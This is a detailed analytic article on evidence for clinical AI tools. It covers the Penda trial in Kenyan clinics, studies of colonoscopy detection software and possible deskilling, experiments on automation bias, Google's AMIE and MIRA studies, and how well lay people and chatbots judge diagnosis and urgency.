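The raw failure rate was slightly higher with the AI. But after adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the AI (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08).

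### Why the two figures point in opposite directions

The paper doesn't explain the reversal, but the most likely cause is that the two groups of officers saw patients at different clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, officers with the AI saw 1,088 of the trial's patients, and those without it saw 401. At the Pipeline clinic, officers with the AI saw 90, and those without it saw 585. If treatment fails more often at some clinics, perhaps because their patients are sicker, the group with more of its patients there will look worse.

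An invented example with two clinics shows how this can happen.

| Treatment failures | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 48 of 1,600 (3%) | 16 of 400 (4%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 4 of 400 (1%) | 32 of 1,600 (2%) |
| Both clinics together | 52 of 2,000 (2.6%) | 48 of 2,000 (2.4%) |

The AI group does better at each clinic but worse overall, because most of its patients attend the clinic where failure is common. Adjustment corrects for this by giving more weight to comparisons within the same clinic.

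The adjusted ratio is therefore the better guide, but it is still uncertain. The trial recorded only 196 failures, fewer than two per officer, so the result depends heavily on the statistical model. The estimates favoured the AI at 14 of the 16 clinics, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because the method pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average.

### Neither a benefit nor proof of no benefit

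The confidence interval includes a 45% reduction in the odds of failure, no effect, and an 8% increase. Agweyu and colleagues put the plausible range at 13 fewer to 1 more failure per 1,000 patients. A clinic would willingly pay a few cents per patient to prevent even five failures per 1,000, the central estimate, but the trial cannot establish that the tool would prevent that many.

The trial was large enough to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%, which was a lot to expect from an assistant whose advice officers could ignore. Bilal Mateen, a senior author, told Michigan Public that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people.

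The trial did not establish that the AI reduced treatment failure. The paper's abstract is less accurate in stating that the AI "did not reduce treatment failure", and Ranji used the trial in much the same way in his reply to the *JAMA* essay. The reviewers attributed no serious event to the AI, but with only 31 deaths and hospital admissions among the patients analysed, the trial could easily have missed a rare harm.

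### Better plans, similar prescriptions

A panel of six Kenyan family physicians also reviewed notes from 2,000 visits. With the AI, the odds of a better rating were 74% higher for the diagnosis, 68% higher for the completeness of the notes and 71% higher for the treatment plan. This broadly confirms the 2025 findings with a panel that OpenAI did not choose. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* reports that the reviewers did not know which officers had used the AI. However, they were still judging notes that the AI had helped to shape.

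Prescribing changed much less. Among patients with a fever of at least 38°C, officers prescribed antibiotics to 76% with the AI and 79% without it. Of the patients given malaria drugs, 6 of 30 in the AI group and 7 of 29 in the other group had a negative or missing malaria test. The trial found no clear difference in diagnosing or treating high blood pressure, or in diagnosing malnutrition in children. Some of these groups were too small for the trial to detect a modest improvement.

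Spending on antibiotics did fall by about 15 cents per patient, perhaps because officers chose cheaper ones. This saving was more than the 4 cents per patient that GPT-4o cost to run, but that figure leaves out the cost of building and maintaining the system.

Better decisions may not measurably improve patients' outcomes. Alastair Denniston, one of the trial's authors, points out that many common conditions get better by themselves. A child with a cold will usually recover even if the officer records the wrong diagnosis. Treating high blood pressure prevents strokes, but rarely within 14 days.

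Patients' behaviour is also an unreliable sign of good care. In the 2025 study, 7.9% of patients given medicines that the physicians judged inappropriate sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those given only appropriate ones. A patient who wants antibiotics may go home satisfied with an unnecessary prescription. If an AI's advice leads the officer to withhold it, the care improves, but the patient could go to another clinic.

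### What officers did with 1,000 red alerts

The trial's most revealing data cover disagreements between the AI and the officer. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts, rated the AI's advice, and judged whether the officer's response to it was justified.

| Experts' rating of the advice | Fully followed | Partly followed | Ignored | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe and appropriate | 180 | 532 | 206 | 918 |
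| Neutral | 6 | 25 | 9 | 40 |
| Unsafe or inappropriate to some degree | 9 | 16 | 17 | 42 |
| All alerts | 195 | 573 | 232 | 1,000 |
| Officer's response judged unjustified | 15 | 487 | 214 | 716 |

The advice was usually good, but officers usually didn't follow all of it. The experts judged 716 of the officers' responses unjustified, including 214 of the 232 cases in which an officer ignored the alert altogether.

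Officers screened out some bad advice, ignoring 40% of the unsafe alerts compared with 22% of the safe ones. But unsafe alerts were so rare that officers ignored 12 safe alerts for every unsafe one they ignored. In the earlier formula for whether review helps, the hypothetical doctor also corrected 40% of the AI's errors but overturned only 5% of its right answers. If ignoring an alert counts as overruling the AI, the officers' judgment helped on balance only if following an unsafe alert was more than 12 times as harmful as ignoring a safe one.

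That calculation is rough because an alert is a comment on the officer's plan rather than a complete decision. In more than two-thirds of the unjustified responses, the officer followed part of the advice, and the missing part could be minor or essential. Penda had also set the AI to give a red alert for missing vital signs, so some alerts concerned an incomplete examination rather than a dangerous treatment. The officer may also have had a good reason that wasn't recorded in the notes, such as a patient who couldn't afford a test.

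Clinicians may have ignored some alerts because of algorithm aversion, but they may also have lacked time. Njeri told Michigan Public that her team may see five or six patients an hour, and that she finds the recommendations helpful about half the time. After several unhelpful alerts, an officer with a full waiting room might reasonably click past the next one and miss something important.

An earlier review suggested that officers were worse at filtering out harmful advice than this. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) examined 1,469 visits from 2024, when officers had to click a button to get advice. The AI gave potentially harmful advice in 115 visits, and in 67 of these (58%) at least part of that advice appeared in the final notes. Yet when the officer's first notes contained a risk, the AI's advice led the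 officer to reduce it only 22% of the time.

When the researchers reviewed the cases with major safety concerns, they found that most involved omissions, such as the AI endorsing a wrong treatment that the officer had already written down. An officer who keeps a bad plan after the AI approves it has lost a chance to correct the mistake, but the AI didn't cause it. This weakens the apparent evidence that officers combined automation bias towards bad advice with aversion to good advice.

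### Would AI alone have done better?

The red alerts show a weakness of augmentation, since good advice can reach a clinician in time and still change little. They also fit the claim that AI alone can outperform a clinician aided by AI, but the trial can't test that claim because an officer saw every patient in both groups.

The AI also depended on the officers for all its information about patients. It could flag a heart rate only because someone had measured it and typed it in. To work alone, it would have to get this information from patients or other staff.

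The experts rated 92% of red alerts safe and appropriate, but this figure also doesn't measure how well the AI would run a clinic. It covers only cases in which the AI flagged a serious problem, not those it wrongly marked green. Korom and colleagues describe a few of the AI's failures, including one in which it did not suggest a safer alternative to a drug that is unsuitable in early pregnancy.

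The safety reports also include two deaths that the AI's warnings might have prevented. One patient was a young adult with chest pain, whose officer was in the group that couldn't see the alerts. The other was an infant with low oxygen levels. The AI generated repeated alerts to give oxygen, but it is unclear whether the officer saw them, because alerts did not display reliably at that early stage.

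Penda could send unresolved red alerts to a senior clinician, who could phone the officer while the patient was still there. This would be more practical than giving the AI the final decision, which would not have put an oxygen mask on the infant. Penda has more than 1,000 visits a day, so even if only 20% ended with an unresolved red alert, the rate it reached with coaching, the senior clinicians would have to make at least 200 calls a day. The clinics would have to reserve the calls for the most dangerous alerts, such as low oxygen in a baby or chest pain with a racing heart.

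## Colonoscopy: what AI assistance does to clinicians' skill and attention

Penda's officers often ignored good advice, but in colonoscopy the main worry is that doctors come to depend on AI and notice less without it.

During a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist passes a flexible tube with a camera through the large bowel, then inspects the lining while slowly withdrawing the tube. The endoscopist aims to find polyps (small growths) and remove adenomas, the kind that can turn into cancer. An endoscopist's adenoma detection rate is the share of their colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma. Patients of endoscopists with higher rates are less likely to develop or die from bowel cancer afterwards, so hospitals treat the rate as a measure of quality.

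### A box around each possible polyp

Computer-aided detection software analyses the live video and draws a box around anything that looks like a polyp, and some systems also make a sound. The endoscopist decides whether the marked spot is a polyp and whether to remove it, so this is a case of a clinician aided by AI.

Randomised trials mostly show that endoscopists find more adenomas when they use AI detection software. *Comparative Performance of Artificial Intelligence‐Based Computer‐Aided Detection Systems for Colorectal Polyps* pooled 48 trials with 38,986 patients. Three widely tested products raised the detection rate by a relative 15% to 26%, which would lift a rate of 30% to between about 34% and 38%.

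The benefit to patients is less certain. According to the review *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, many of the extra adenomas are tiny, and no randomised trial has yet shown that the software reduces bowel cancer or deaths from it. Endoscopists using the software also remove 11% to 39% more polyps that turn out to be harmless.

Results in routine practice vary too. In the randomised trial *Artificial intelligence assisted colorectal lesion detection in private practices*, highly experienced endoscopists gained nothing from the software. But *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026) studied US veterans' hospitals randomly selected to receive the software. The gain in adenoma detection was 4 percentage points across more than 334,000 colonoscopies, according to the American Gastroenterological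 Association's news report *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*.

### Detection without AI at four Polish centres

These trials compared colonoscopies with and without AI, but did not test whether using AI changes how well doctors work without it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for such a change at four Polish centres that introduced the software in late 2021. From then on, it switched on or off automatically depending on the date. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after, excluding each centre's first 100 procedures with the new system in place.

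The 19 endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4%) and in 145 of 648 afterwards (22.4%). At the old rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of those 648 people. The 95% confidence interval for the drop was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. Each endoscopist had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years of experience.

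Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to AI prompts become less motivated and less focused without them. They also conclude that if working with AI makes doctors perform worse without it, the comparison groups in randomised trials may have done worse than ordinary doctors, which would exaggerate the benefit of AI.

### Other explanations for the drop

The study was observational, and other things besides the software changed between the two periods. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the analysis rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, counting those done with AI. Busier endoscopists may have withdrawn the camera faster, but the researchers had no data on withdrawal times.

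The later patients were also younger, with a median age of 59 rather than 62, which should have lowered detection because adenomas were more than twice as common in people over 60. But more of them were men, who have more adenomas, which should have raised it. Adjusting for sex and for whether patients were over 60 made almost no difference to the result. However, the researchers did not know why 37% of the patients had come for a colonoscopy, so they could not adjust fully for differences in risk.

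The results with AI make it more plausible that the mix of patients changed. In the second period, endoscopists using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, below the 28.4% they had found without it a few months earlier. Either the endoscopists had become worse by more than the AI could offset, or the later patients had fewer adenomas.

The drop was also uneven. Detection fell from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five female endoscopists and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 men, a change that could easily be due to chance. It fell most at the centres that had the highest rates beforehand. Budzyń and colleagues note that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones, though that would not explain why the overall rate fell.

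Even if AI caused the drop, "deskilling" may be the wrong word for it, because a lapse in attention is more plausible than a loss of skill. Budzyń and colleagues argue that time alone is unlikely to explain their result, since the skills of such experienced doctors would hardly change in a few months. By the same reasoning, the doctors are unlikely to have forgotten what an adenoma looks like. A lapse in attention should also be easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

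### The critics and the authors' reply

In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the study, accepted the finding but disputed its meaning, calling it "skill reallocation". A doctor who can rely on software to spot polyps may put less effort into scanning each frame and more into exposing the whole lining or deciding which growths matter. They consider this unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the software is off or wrong.

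The Polish data offer little support for this explanation, though it is plausible. Doctors who had put more effort into exposing the lining should have found more adenomas that way, or at least more of the dangerous, advanced ones, but the number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy stayed at about 0.06.

In their reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori were more cautious than many headlines about the study. They described their work as designed to generate hypotheses and said researchers still needed to determine "whether this effect is genuine".

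### Later tests in Norway and Japan

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted colonoscopies in which the endoscopist found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. This is easier to record than adenoma detection, which requires a laboratory result.

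| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group was clearly better or worse after AI than before it. For the experienced endoscopists, the 95% confidence interval ran from 24% lower odds of finding a polyp to 12% higher, which excludes the 31% reduction that Budzyń and colleagues reported after adjustment.

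This doesn't refute the Polish study, because the Norwegian endoscopists had stopped using AI altogether, while the Polish ones were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may disappear once doctors stop using AI completely. A simpler possibility is that the experienced Norwegians never relied on the software, so removing it would not have affected them. AI didn't help them even when it was on, perhaps because they paid it little attention.

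A three-year study at one Japanese centre is closer to the Polish situation, because its endoscopists kept alternating between rooms with and without AI. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, analysed 4,712 matched colonoscopies and found no decline in detection without AI, and endoscopists who started with high detection rates improved. But improvement from three years of ordinary practice could have hidden a small loss. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an accompanying editorial, notes that the research team included developers of the software. It also wrongly describes the Polish drop as greatest among less experienced endoscopists, when all 19 were experienced.

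Henry and East (2026) note in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* that, in the Japanese data, endoscopists found more invasive cancers and high-grade adenomas without AI than with it. They suggest that the software draws attention away from serious growths and toward trivial ones.

The counts in *Reply to Henry and East*, from Okumura's team, weaken this argument. There were 79 high-grade adenomas without AI and 72 with it, in groups of equal size. The reply also gives these as 4.6% and 3.0%, but the percentages seem to be shares of all the adenomas found, and AI lowers that share by finding more small ones. The gap in cancers is harder to dismiss, at 31 without AI and 16 with it. But these cancers averaged 2 centimetres across, and Okumura's team argues that differences between the patients more likely explain the gap than endoscopists overlooking tumours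 of that size.

The evidence for lasting deskilling is weak. One study found a drop that could have other causes, and two others found no drop. Doctors who switch between working with and without AI could still become less attentive in the short term. Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, which could test for this by having two groups of endoscopists start using AI at different times, so that a change in patients or workload affects both.

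### Attention while the software is on

AI may also change how doctors look at the screen. In an eye-tracking experiment by Troya and colleagues, endoscopists moved their eyes less when the software was on and more often mistook normal lining for polyps. Levartovsky and Kopylov, in another letter about the Polish study, take this to mean that doctors wait for the software's boxes instead of searching. Waiting is a problem because the software can mark only what is in the camera's view. Current systems don't warn doctors who have withdrawn the scope too quickly or missed part of the lining.

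Frequent prompts can also lose their effect. *Computer-Aided Colonoscopy Alert Fatigue and Its Effect on Adenoma Detection* analysed 1,700 colonoscopies at a Montreal hospital. With AI, the adenoma detection rate was 49.9% in an endoscopist's first three procedures of the day and 39.9% in later ones. Without AI, it stayed at about 40% all day, so AI made almost no difference after the third procedure. Like Penda's officers with their red alerts, the endoscopists may have begun to ignore the prompts.

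### Experiments with deliberately wrong advice

These colonoscopy studies don't show how often doctors accept wrong advice. Researchers have given clinicians false advice on purpose to measure automation bias directly. Two of the best-known experiments date from 2023.

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which may have built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists graded about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced graded 82% correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong.

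Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested 457 hospital clinicians on written cases of acute breathing failure with chest X-rays. Without AI, they were right about the cause 73% of the time. Predictions from a standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points. Predictions from a deliberately biased model, which, for example, predicted pneumonia whenever the patient was 80 or older, lowered accuracy by 11.3 points.

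The harm from biased advice was thus about four times the gain from ordinary advice. At that ratio, a hospital would lose accuracy overall if more than about one in five predictions were biased this way. Most hospital software probably has a lower rate of biased predictions on average, but the rate could be that high for a particular group, such as the very old.

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) repeated the test with an LLM in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. They gave 44 doctors in Pakistan ChatGPT advice on six written cases. Half the cases contained planted errors for one randomly assigned group, while the other group received ordinary advice. The doctors could ignore the advice and use other resources. The group with ordinary advice scored 84.9%, and the group with planted errors scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference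 was 14 percentage points.

In all three experiments, the errors were more common than they should be in a well-tested product. Doctors could therefore catch either a larger or a smaller share of errors in practice. Frequent errors may make doctors suspicious, while doctors who see one in 500 may have stopped checking by the time it appears.

### A safeguard that can wear down

A clinician can catch an AI's mistakes only by noticing things the AI did not. Suppose 100 adenomas appear on camera. The software marks 90, and an attentive endoscopist spots 7 of the other 10, so together they miss 3. If the endoscopist spots only 5 of those 10 after months of following the boxes the software draws, they miss 5. Missed adenomas have risen by two-thirds, although the software performs as well as before.

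The studies in Poland, Norway and Japan measured how many patients had a polyp or adenoma found with the software off. A hospital that relies on endoscopists as a safeguard also needs to know how often they find polyps that the software fails to mark while it is on. Neither those studies nor the hospital's overall detection rate measures this directly. Researchers could measure it by replaying recorded procedures and checking which polyps the doctor found that the software had not marked.

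Emanuel and his co-authors treat clinicians' loss of skill as a reason to let AI work alone, but AI can't do a colonoscopy alone because a person still has to steer the camera.

### Remedies and how far they have been tested

Van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular practice with AI switched off, either on patients or in simulation. No trial has tested whether this preserves skill. The Polish endoscopists were already doing 47% of their colonoscopies without AI when their detection rate fell. If AI caused the fall, alternating between colonoscopies with and without AI is not enough, and practice may need to include feedback on what the doctor missed.

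Another proposal is for clinicians to record their own judgment before they see the AI's. This suits mammograms better than live colonoscopy video, where the AI's box appears as soon as the polyp does. Answering first did not make doctors more accurate in Everett's trial. The better argument for the habit is that it might protect skill, but the trial was too short to test this.

The review *Artificial intelligence in advanced endoscopic imaging* recommends teaching clinicians what kinds of mistakes AI makes. All the doctors in Qazi's trial had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically, and wrong advice still misled them. The trial had no untrained group, so the training may have reduced the problem without eliminating it. Showing clinicians the AI's reasoning has done little better. Some of the clinicians in Jabbour's study were shown which parts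 of the X-ray had influenced the prediction. The biased model lowered their accuracy by 9.1 points, which was not clearly different from the 11.3-point drop without explanations.

Budzyń and Romańczyk told The Hospitalist, a medical magazine, that endoscopists should monitor their own detection rates with and without AI. This is easy, but one doctor's rate varies too much by chance to be very informative. Even if a doctor's true rate stayed the same, the measured rate would fall by at least six percentage points between two batches of 100 colonoscopies about one time in six. Reliably detecting a real drop from 28% to 22% would take roughly 800 unaided colonoscopies in each period, so departments should pool their results.

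Hospitals also have to decide when trainees should start using AI. An editorial quoted in the limbic's *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* warns that it may become a crutch that hides a trainee's weaknesses until it is removed. Pedersen and colleagues recommend giving it to trainees first, because the less experienced endoscopists in their study gained most. But those endoscopists had already done at least 100 colonoscopies before the study, and three of the seven did 25 or fewer after the AI was removed. The study therefore provides little evidence about people who learn with AI from the first day. A training programme could have beginners reach an acceptable detection rate before introducing AI, then keep testing them without it.

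## AI that interviews patients, with and without a supervising physician

Penda's officers and the Polish endoscopists saw their patients themselves, so they had their own information to compare with the AI's. A doctor who reads the transcript of an AI interview has only the answers to the questions the AI asked. A person who types symptoms into a general chatbot at home has no doctor checking anything.

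Google's Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer (AMIE) is an LLM system that interviews patients by text chat. *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (2025) found that AMIE diagnosed more accurately than primary care physicians across 159 simulated cases, which supports the case for AI alone. Google's researchers have since concentrated on versions that work under a physician's supervision.

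### Interview first, advice after approval

*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes guardrailed AMIE, a version of AMIE that interviews patients but leaves all individual medical advice to a doctor. Individual advice means a diagnosis, or a recommendation about tests, treatment or lifestyle, tailored to the patient.

Suppose a man has had a cough for three weeks. His consultation would go like this:

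1. AMIE asks about his symptoms, past illnesses, medicines and family history until it can draw up a list of possible diagnoses.
2. It asks more specific questions to narrow the list, without telling him what is on it.
3. It summarises what he has said, invites corrections and tells him that a physician will see the conversation.
4. It writes a medical note with a proposed diagnosis and plan, and drafts a message to him explaining both.
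5. A physician reads the note beside the full transcript and edits anything that needs changing. The physician then either sends the message or arranges to speak to him.

If a patient asks whether he has cancer, AMIE has to reply that it can't discuss specific possibilities. A second AI program checks each reply before the patient sees it and tries up to three times to remove any advice.

AMIE interviews patients in place of a nurse or doctor, but a physician still supervises. The physician can review the case hours later, when the patient is no longer online.

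### The simulated test of guardrailed AMIE

Vedadi and colleagues tested the arrangement with actors playing patients in 60 scenarios. Each actor played the same scenario once with AMIE, once with an early-career physician, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. Like AMIE, the human interviewers had to withhold advice. Twenty physicians with more experience then reviewed the notes and messages without knowing which interviewer had written them, and an independent panel rated the results.

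| | AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews free of individual advice | 90% | 92% | 72% |
| Correct diagnosis ranked first | 82% | 63% | 53% |
| Message approved, with or without edits | 93% | 93% | 80% |
| Overall quality after review rated favourably | 68% | 43% | 35% |

The comparison between AMIE and the human interviewers is of limited value. Doctors rarely interview patients by typing, and almost never without telling them what they think is wrong. Vedadi and colleagues gave them no special training in either and warn against treating the scores as a measure of their ordinary ability. An AI program, not a physician, graded the diagnoses in the second row.

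The reviewing physicians' edits improved the diagnosis in 4 of AMIE's 60 cases and made it worse in 13. The same group of reviewers improved the diagnosis in 12 of the early-career physicians' cases and 10 of those from the nurse practitioners and physician assistants. This fits the earlier formula for whether review helps, because AMIE's first diagnosis was more often right. Regression to the mean could also explain part of the pattern.

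However, the reviewers also made changes that diagnostic quality doesn't fully capture, such as adding instructions to seek more urgent care and correcting details that AMIE had got wrong. In one case, AMIE overlooked a patient's pain in the upper right abdomen, so it rated an inflamed gallbladder as less likely. Editing also tended to improve follow-up plans, but it made the choice of tests worse.

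The panel judged that reviewers had edited AMIE's message to the patient inappropriately in 43% of cases. Reviewers and panel members may just have disagreed about what good care was. Because the patients were actors, nobody could see whose version would have worked better.

Reviewing a case took physicians about 40% less time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier AMIE study. Typed consultations are slow, so the saving over an ordinary appointment could be smaller. The reviewers found the work demanding, partly because AMIE's notes were much longer than the human interviewers' notes.

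### AMIE in a Boston clinic

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) was the first test with real patients. AMIE interviewed them up to five days before an urgent appointment at a Boston primary care clinic. This version told patients which diagnoses were possible, as topics to discuss with their doctor. The doctor received the transcript and a summary before the appointment, but the researchers hid AMIE's treatment plan from both doctor and patient.

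The study accepted English-speaking adults who were already patients of the clinic and had a single complaint that clinic staff had already judged not to be an emergency. It excluded pregnant women and people with mental health complaints. Participants needed a computer because the monitoring system did not work with phones.

Between April and November 2025, the clinic scheduled 1,452 urgent visits. Of the patients eligible for the study, 140 agreed by phone to take part, 114 started a chat and 100 finished one. Most of the 14 who did not finish had technical trouble or did not follow the study's procedure. Two others turned out during the chat to have a pregnancy-related or mental health concern, although their charts gave another reason for the visit. Screening patients by their charts will therefore sometimes let through people the system is not meant to handle.

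A physician watched every chat live by screen sharing, with their camera and microphone off. The physician had to stop the chat if the patient might harm themselves or someone else, became very distressed by the AI, asked to stop, or seemed at risk of clinical harm from the conversation. Afterwards, the physician talked to the patient and corrected any mistakes.

No chat met the criteria for stopping, but the supervising physician added something on three occasions, once to ask about symptoms to rule out an emergency, once to explain when to seek emergency care, and once to correct AMIE's claim that a past operation was still to come. The first two additions filled gaps that could matter if no physician were watching.

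### Agreement with the final diagnosis

Eight weeks after the appointments, three internists reviewed the records of the 98 patients who had attended and decided on each one's final diagnosis. AMIE had ranked that diagnosis, or something very close to it, first in 55 cases (56%) and among its top three in 73 (about 75%). AMIE's full list of up to seven diagnoses included it in 88 cases (90%).

The 90% figure comes from a lenient measure, because the doctor still has to do most of the work of choosing among seven possibilities. The final diagnosis was also not fully independent of AMIE. The treating doctors could read its list before the appointment, and in 52 cases no test confirmed the diagnosis. If the list influenced a doctor in one of those cases, AMIE and the doctor would agree even if both were wrong. AMIE did slightly better in the untested cases than in the 46 with a confirming test,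 but this could be due to chance or because the untested cases were easier.

Physicians who did not know the source then compared AMIE's diagnoses and hidden plans with those of the treating doctors. They found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or in how appropriate and safe the plans were. The treating doctors' plans were more practical and cost-effective.

The doctors had an advantage because they could examine the patient, read the medical record and see AMIE's interview. AMIE had only the chat, which may be why it considered more diseases and proposed less economical plans. This supports using AMIE to prepare for an appointment more than to replace one.

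Doctors mostly liked having the interview. Those who had read the material called it helpful for preparation in 75% of their 44 surveys, and said it had definitely or probably changed what they did in 57%. In another 16 surveys, the doctor had not had a chance to read it.

### The limits of a feasibility study

Brodeur and colleagues studied whether a clinic could run such interviews and whether patients would accept them. The study had no comparison group of patients who went without AMIE, so it cannot show whether AMIE made patients healthier, shortened appointments or prevented errors.

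A hundred chats are also too few to rule out uncommon dangers. If physicians needed to stop 3% of such chats, there would still be about a 1 in 20 chance of seeing no stops in 100 chats. The patients knew a physician was watching, which may have made them more cooperative. They were also younger than the clinic's usual urgent patients. None needed emergency care, so the study did not test how AMIE handles a real emergency.

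The monitoring also didn't save any labour, because each patient took up one physician for the whole chat and another for the appointment. That is reasonable in a first safety study, but a clinic short of doctors couldn't run the service that way.

### AMIE and MIRA in *Nature*

In June 2026, *Nature* published two studies of AI that covered treatment as well as diagnosis. Both were simulations, though one used real patients' records.

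*Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* (Liévin, Palepu and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of AMIE that follows a patient over several visits and consults clinical guidelines. Actors played 100 patients, each with three visits, and AMIE and 21 primary care physicians treated the same cases by text. Specialists rated AMIE's overall plan appropriate in 95% of first visits, compared with 72% for the physicians. By the third visit, the figures were 98% and 81%.

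AMIE's largest lead was in how precisely it specified treatments, such as naming an antibiotic with its dose and duration. In ordinary practice, ordering software and pharmacists help physicians with those details, but the physicians in the study had neither. The physicians worked in Canada and India and the cases followed British guidelines, though the physicians could read the guidelines too. Liévin and colleagues say that the system is not ready for real-world use.

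AMIE had a clear lead in these simulations but not in the Boston clinic, where doctors wrote more practical and economical plans. The two studies aren't directly comparable because they used different versions of AMIE and different ratings. The settings may also have contributed to the different results, since a simulated case has no price list or waiting time for a scan, and a real doctor can examine the patient.

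The second study, *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* (Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues, 2026), tested MIRA (Medical Intelligence for Reasoning and Action), an AI agent that carries out a series of actions by itself. MIRA worked on 574 past emergency cases from Boston, using a copy of a hospital record system that was not connected to any real hospital. It questioned a second AI playing the patient, which answered from the real patient's recorded history. MIRA then ordered tests, read the results, made a diagnosis, prescribed drugs and arranged operations or admission.

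On 311 of these cases, MIRA's diagnosis was right 87.8% of the time, compared with 78.1% for four board-certified physicians using the same system. But every patient had one of eight diseases, such as appendicitis or pneumonia, and the researchers had removed cases with too little information to make the diagnosis. A real emergency department also sees people with hundreds of other conditions, or with nothing seriously wrong. The simulated patient gave consistent answers 99% of the time, and a frightened person in pain would probably be less consistent.

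A separate experiment tested whether MIRA sent the right people home. MIRA admitted all 38 patients who needed admission, and also 9 of the 42 who did not. Erring toward admission is sensible, but admitting a fifth of the patients who could have gone home would strain an overcrowded hospital.

Ferber and colleagues argue that medical agents should not currently replace clinicians. They expect hospitals to start by giving agents narrow jobs, such as listing a patient's medicines, with a physician reviewing the work. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to presentation of two new medical AI models*, the radiologist Ignacio Miranda Gómez said that the most advanced systems can now match or beat doctors at specific clinical tasks. His statement is a fair summary of the two papers if "specific" is read strictly, since neither system treated a patient.

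### People using chatbots on their own

Many people already ask general chatbots about their health. Kabrel, Stade and colleagues (2026) point out in *Conversational AI should fill the white space in mental health care* that these products follow no validated clinical protocol and that no clinician oversees them. They are also free and easy to reach, and the realistic alternative is sometimes no help at all.

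Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford tested how well people use large language models for medical advice in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, a 2025 preprint that *Nature Medicine* later published. They gave 1,298 people medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. Some participants used one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and the rest used any source they liked, such as a search engine.

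| | Models alone | People using the models |
|---|---|---|
| Identified a relevant condition | 94.9% | Under 34.5% |
| Chose the right level of care | 56.3% | Under 44.2% |

People with a chatbot did no better than those without one. In the conversations, participants left out important facts and did not always pick the right answer from the possibilities a model gave them.

All three models are now old, and the participants were imagining an illness. Someone in real pain might describe their symptoms more fully, or be too ill to describe them well. Newer models may ask better questions. Still, the gap between 95% and 35% is too large to ignore, and a higher score on written cases would not by itself close it.

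Suppose 60% of people give the chatbot the facts it needs, the model is right in 95% of those conversations, and 60% of the people who get a right answer recognise it and act on it. Then only 34% of people do the right thing (0.60 × 0.95 × 0.60). A model that was never wrong would raise this to 36%, while one that asked enough questions to get the facts from 90% of people would raise it to 51%. These percentages are invented, but the pattern is the same as with follow-up after eye screening.

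This also helps explain why AMIE did better with real patients than the chatbots did with Bean's participants. AMIE asked the questions, checked its summary with the patient and passed everything to a doctor who would see the patient within days. The patient had to answer honestly and come to the appointment, but didn't have to work out which details mattered or choose between seven diagnoses.

### Judging urgency

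For someone using a chatbot alone, knowing how soon to get help may matter more than knowing the name of the disease. The models in Bean's study were much worse at judging this than at naming the disease, and chose the right level of care only 56% of the time even when no human user was involved.

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer product, ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026. The researchers varied the details of 60 cases written by clinicians to produce 960 responses. In 52% of the responses to emergencies, the product recommended less urgent care than the patient needed. It recognised textbook emergencies such as stroke, but in some cases of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, it recommended seeing a doctor within a day or two.

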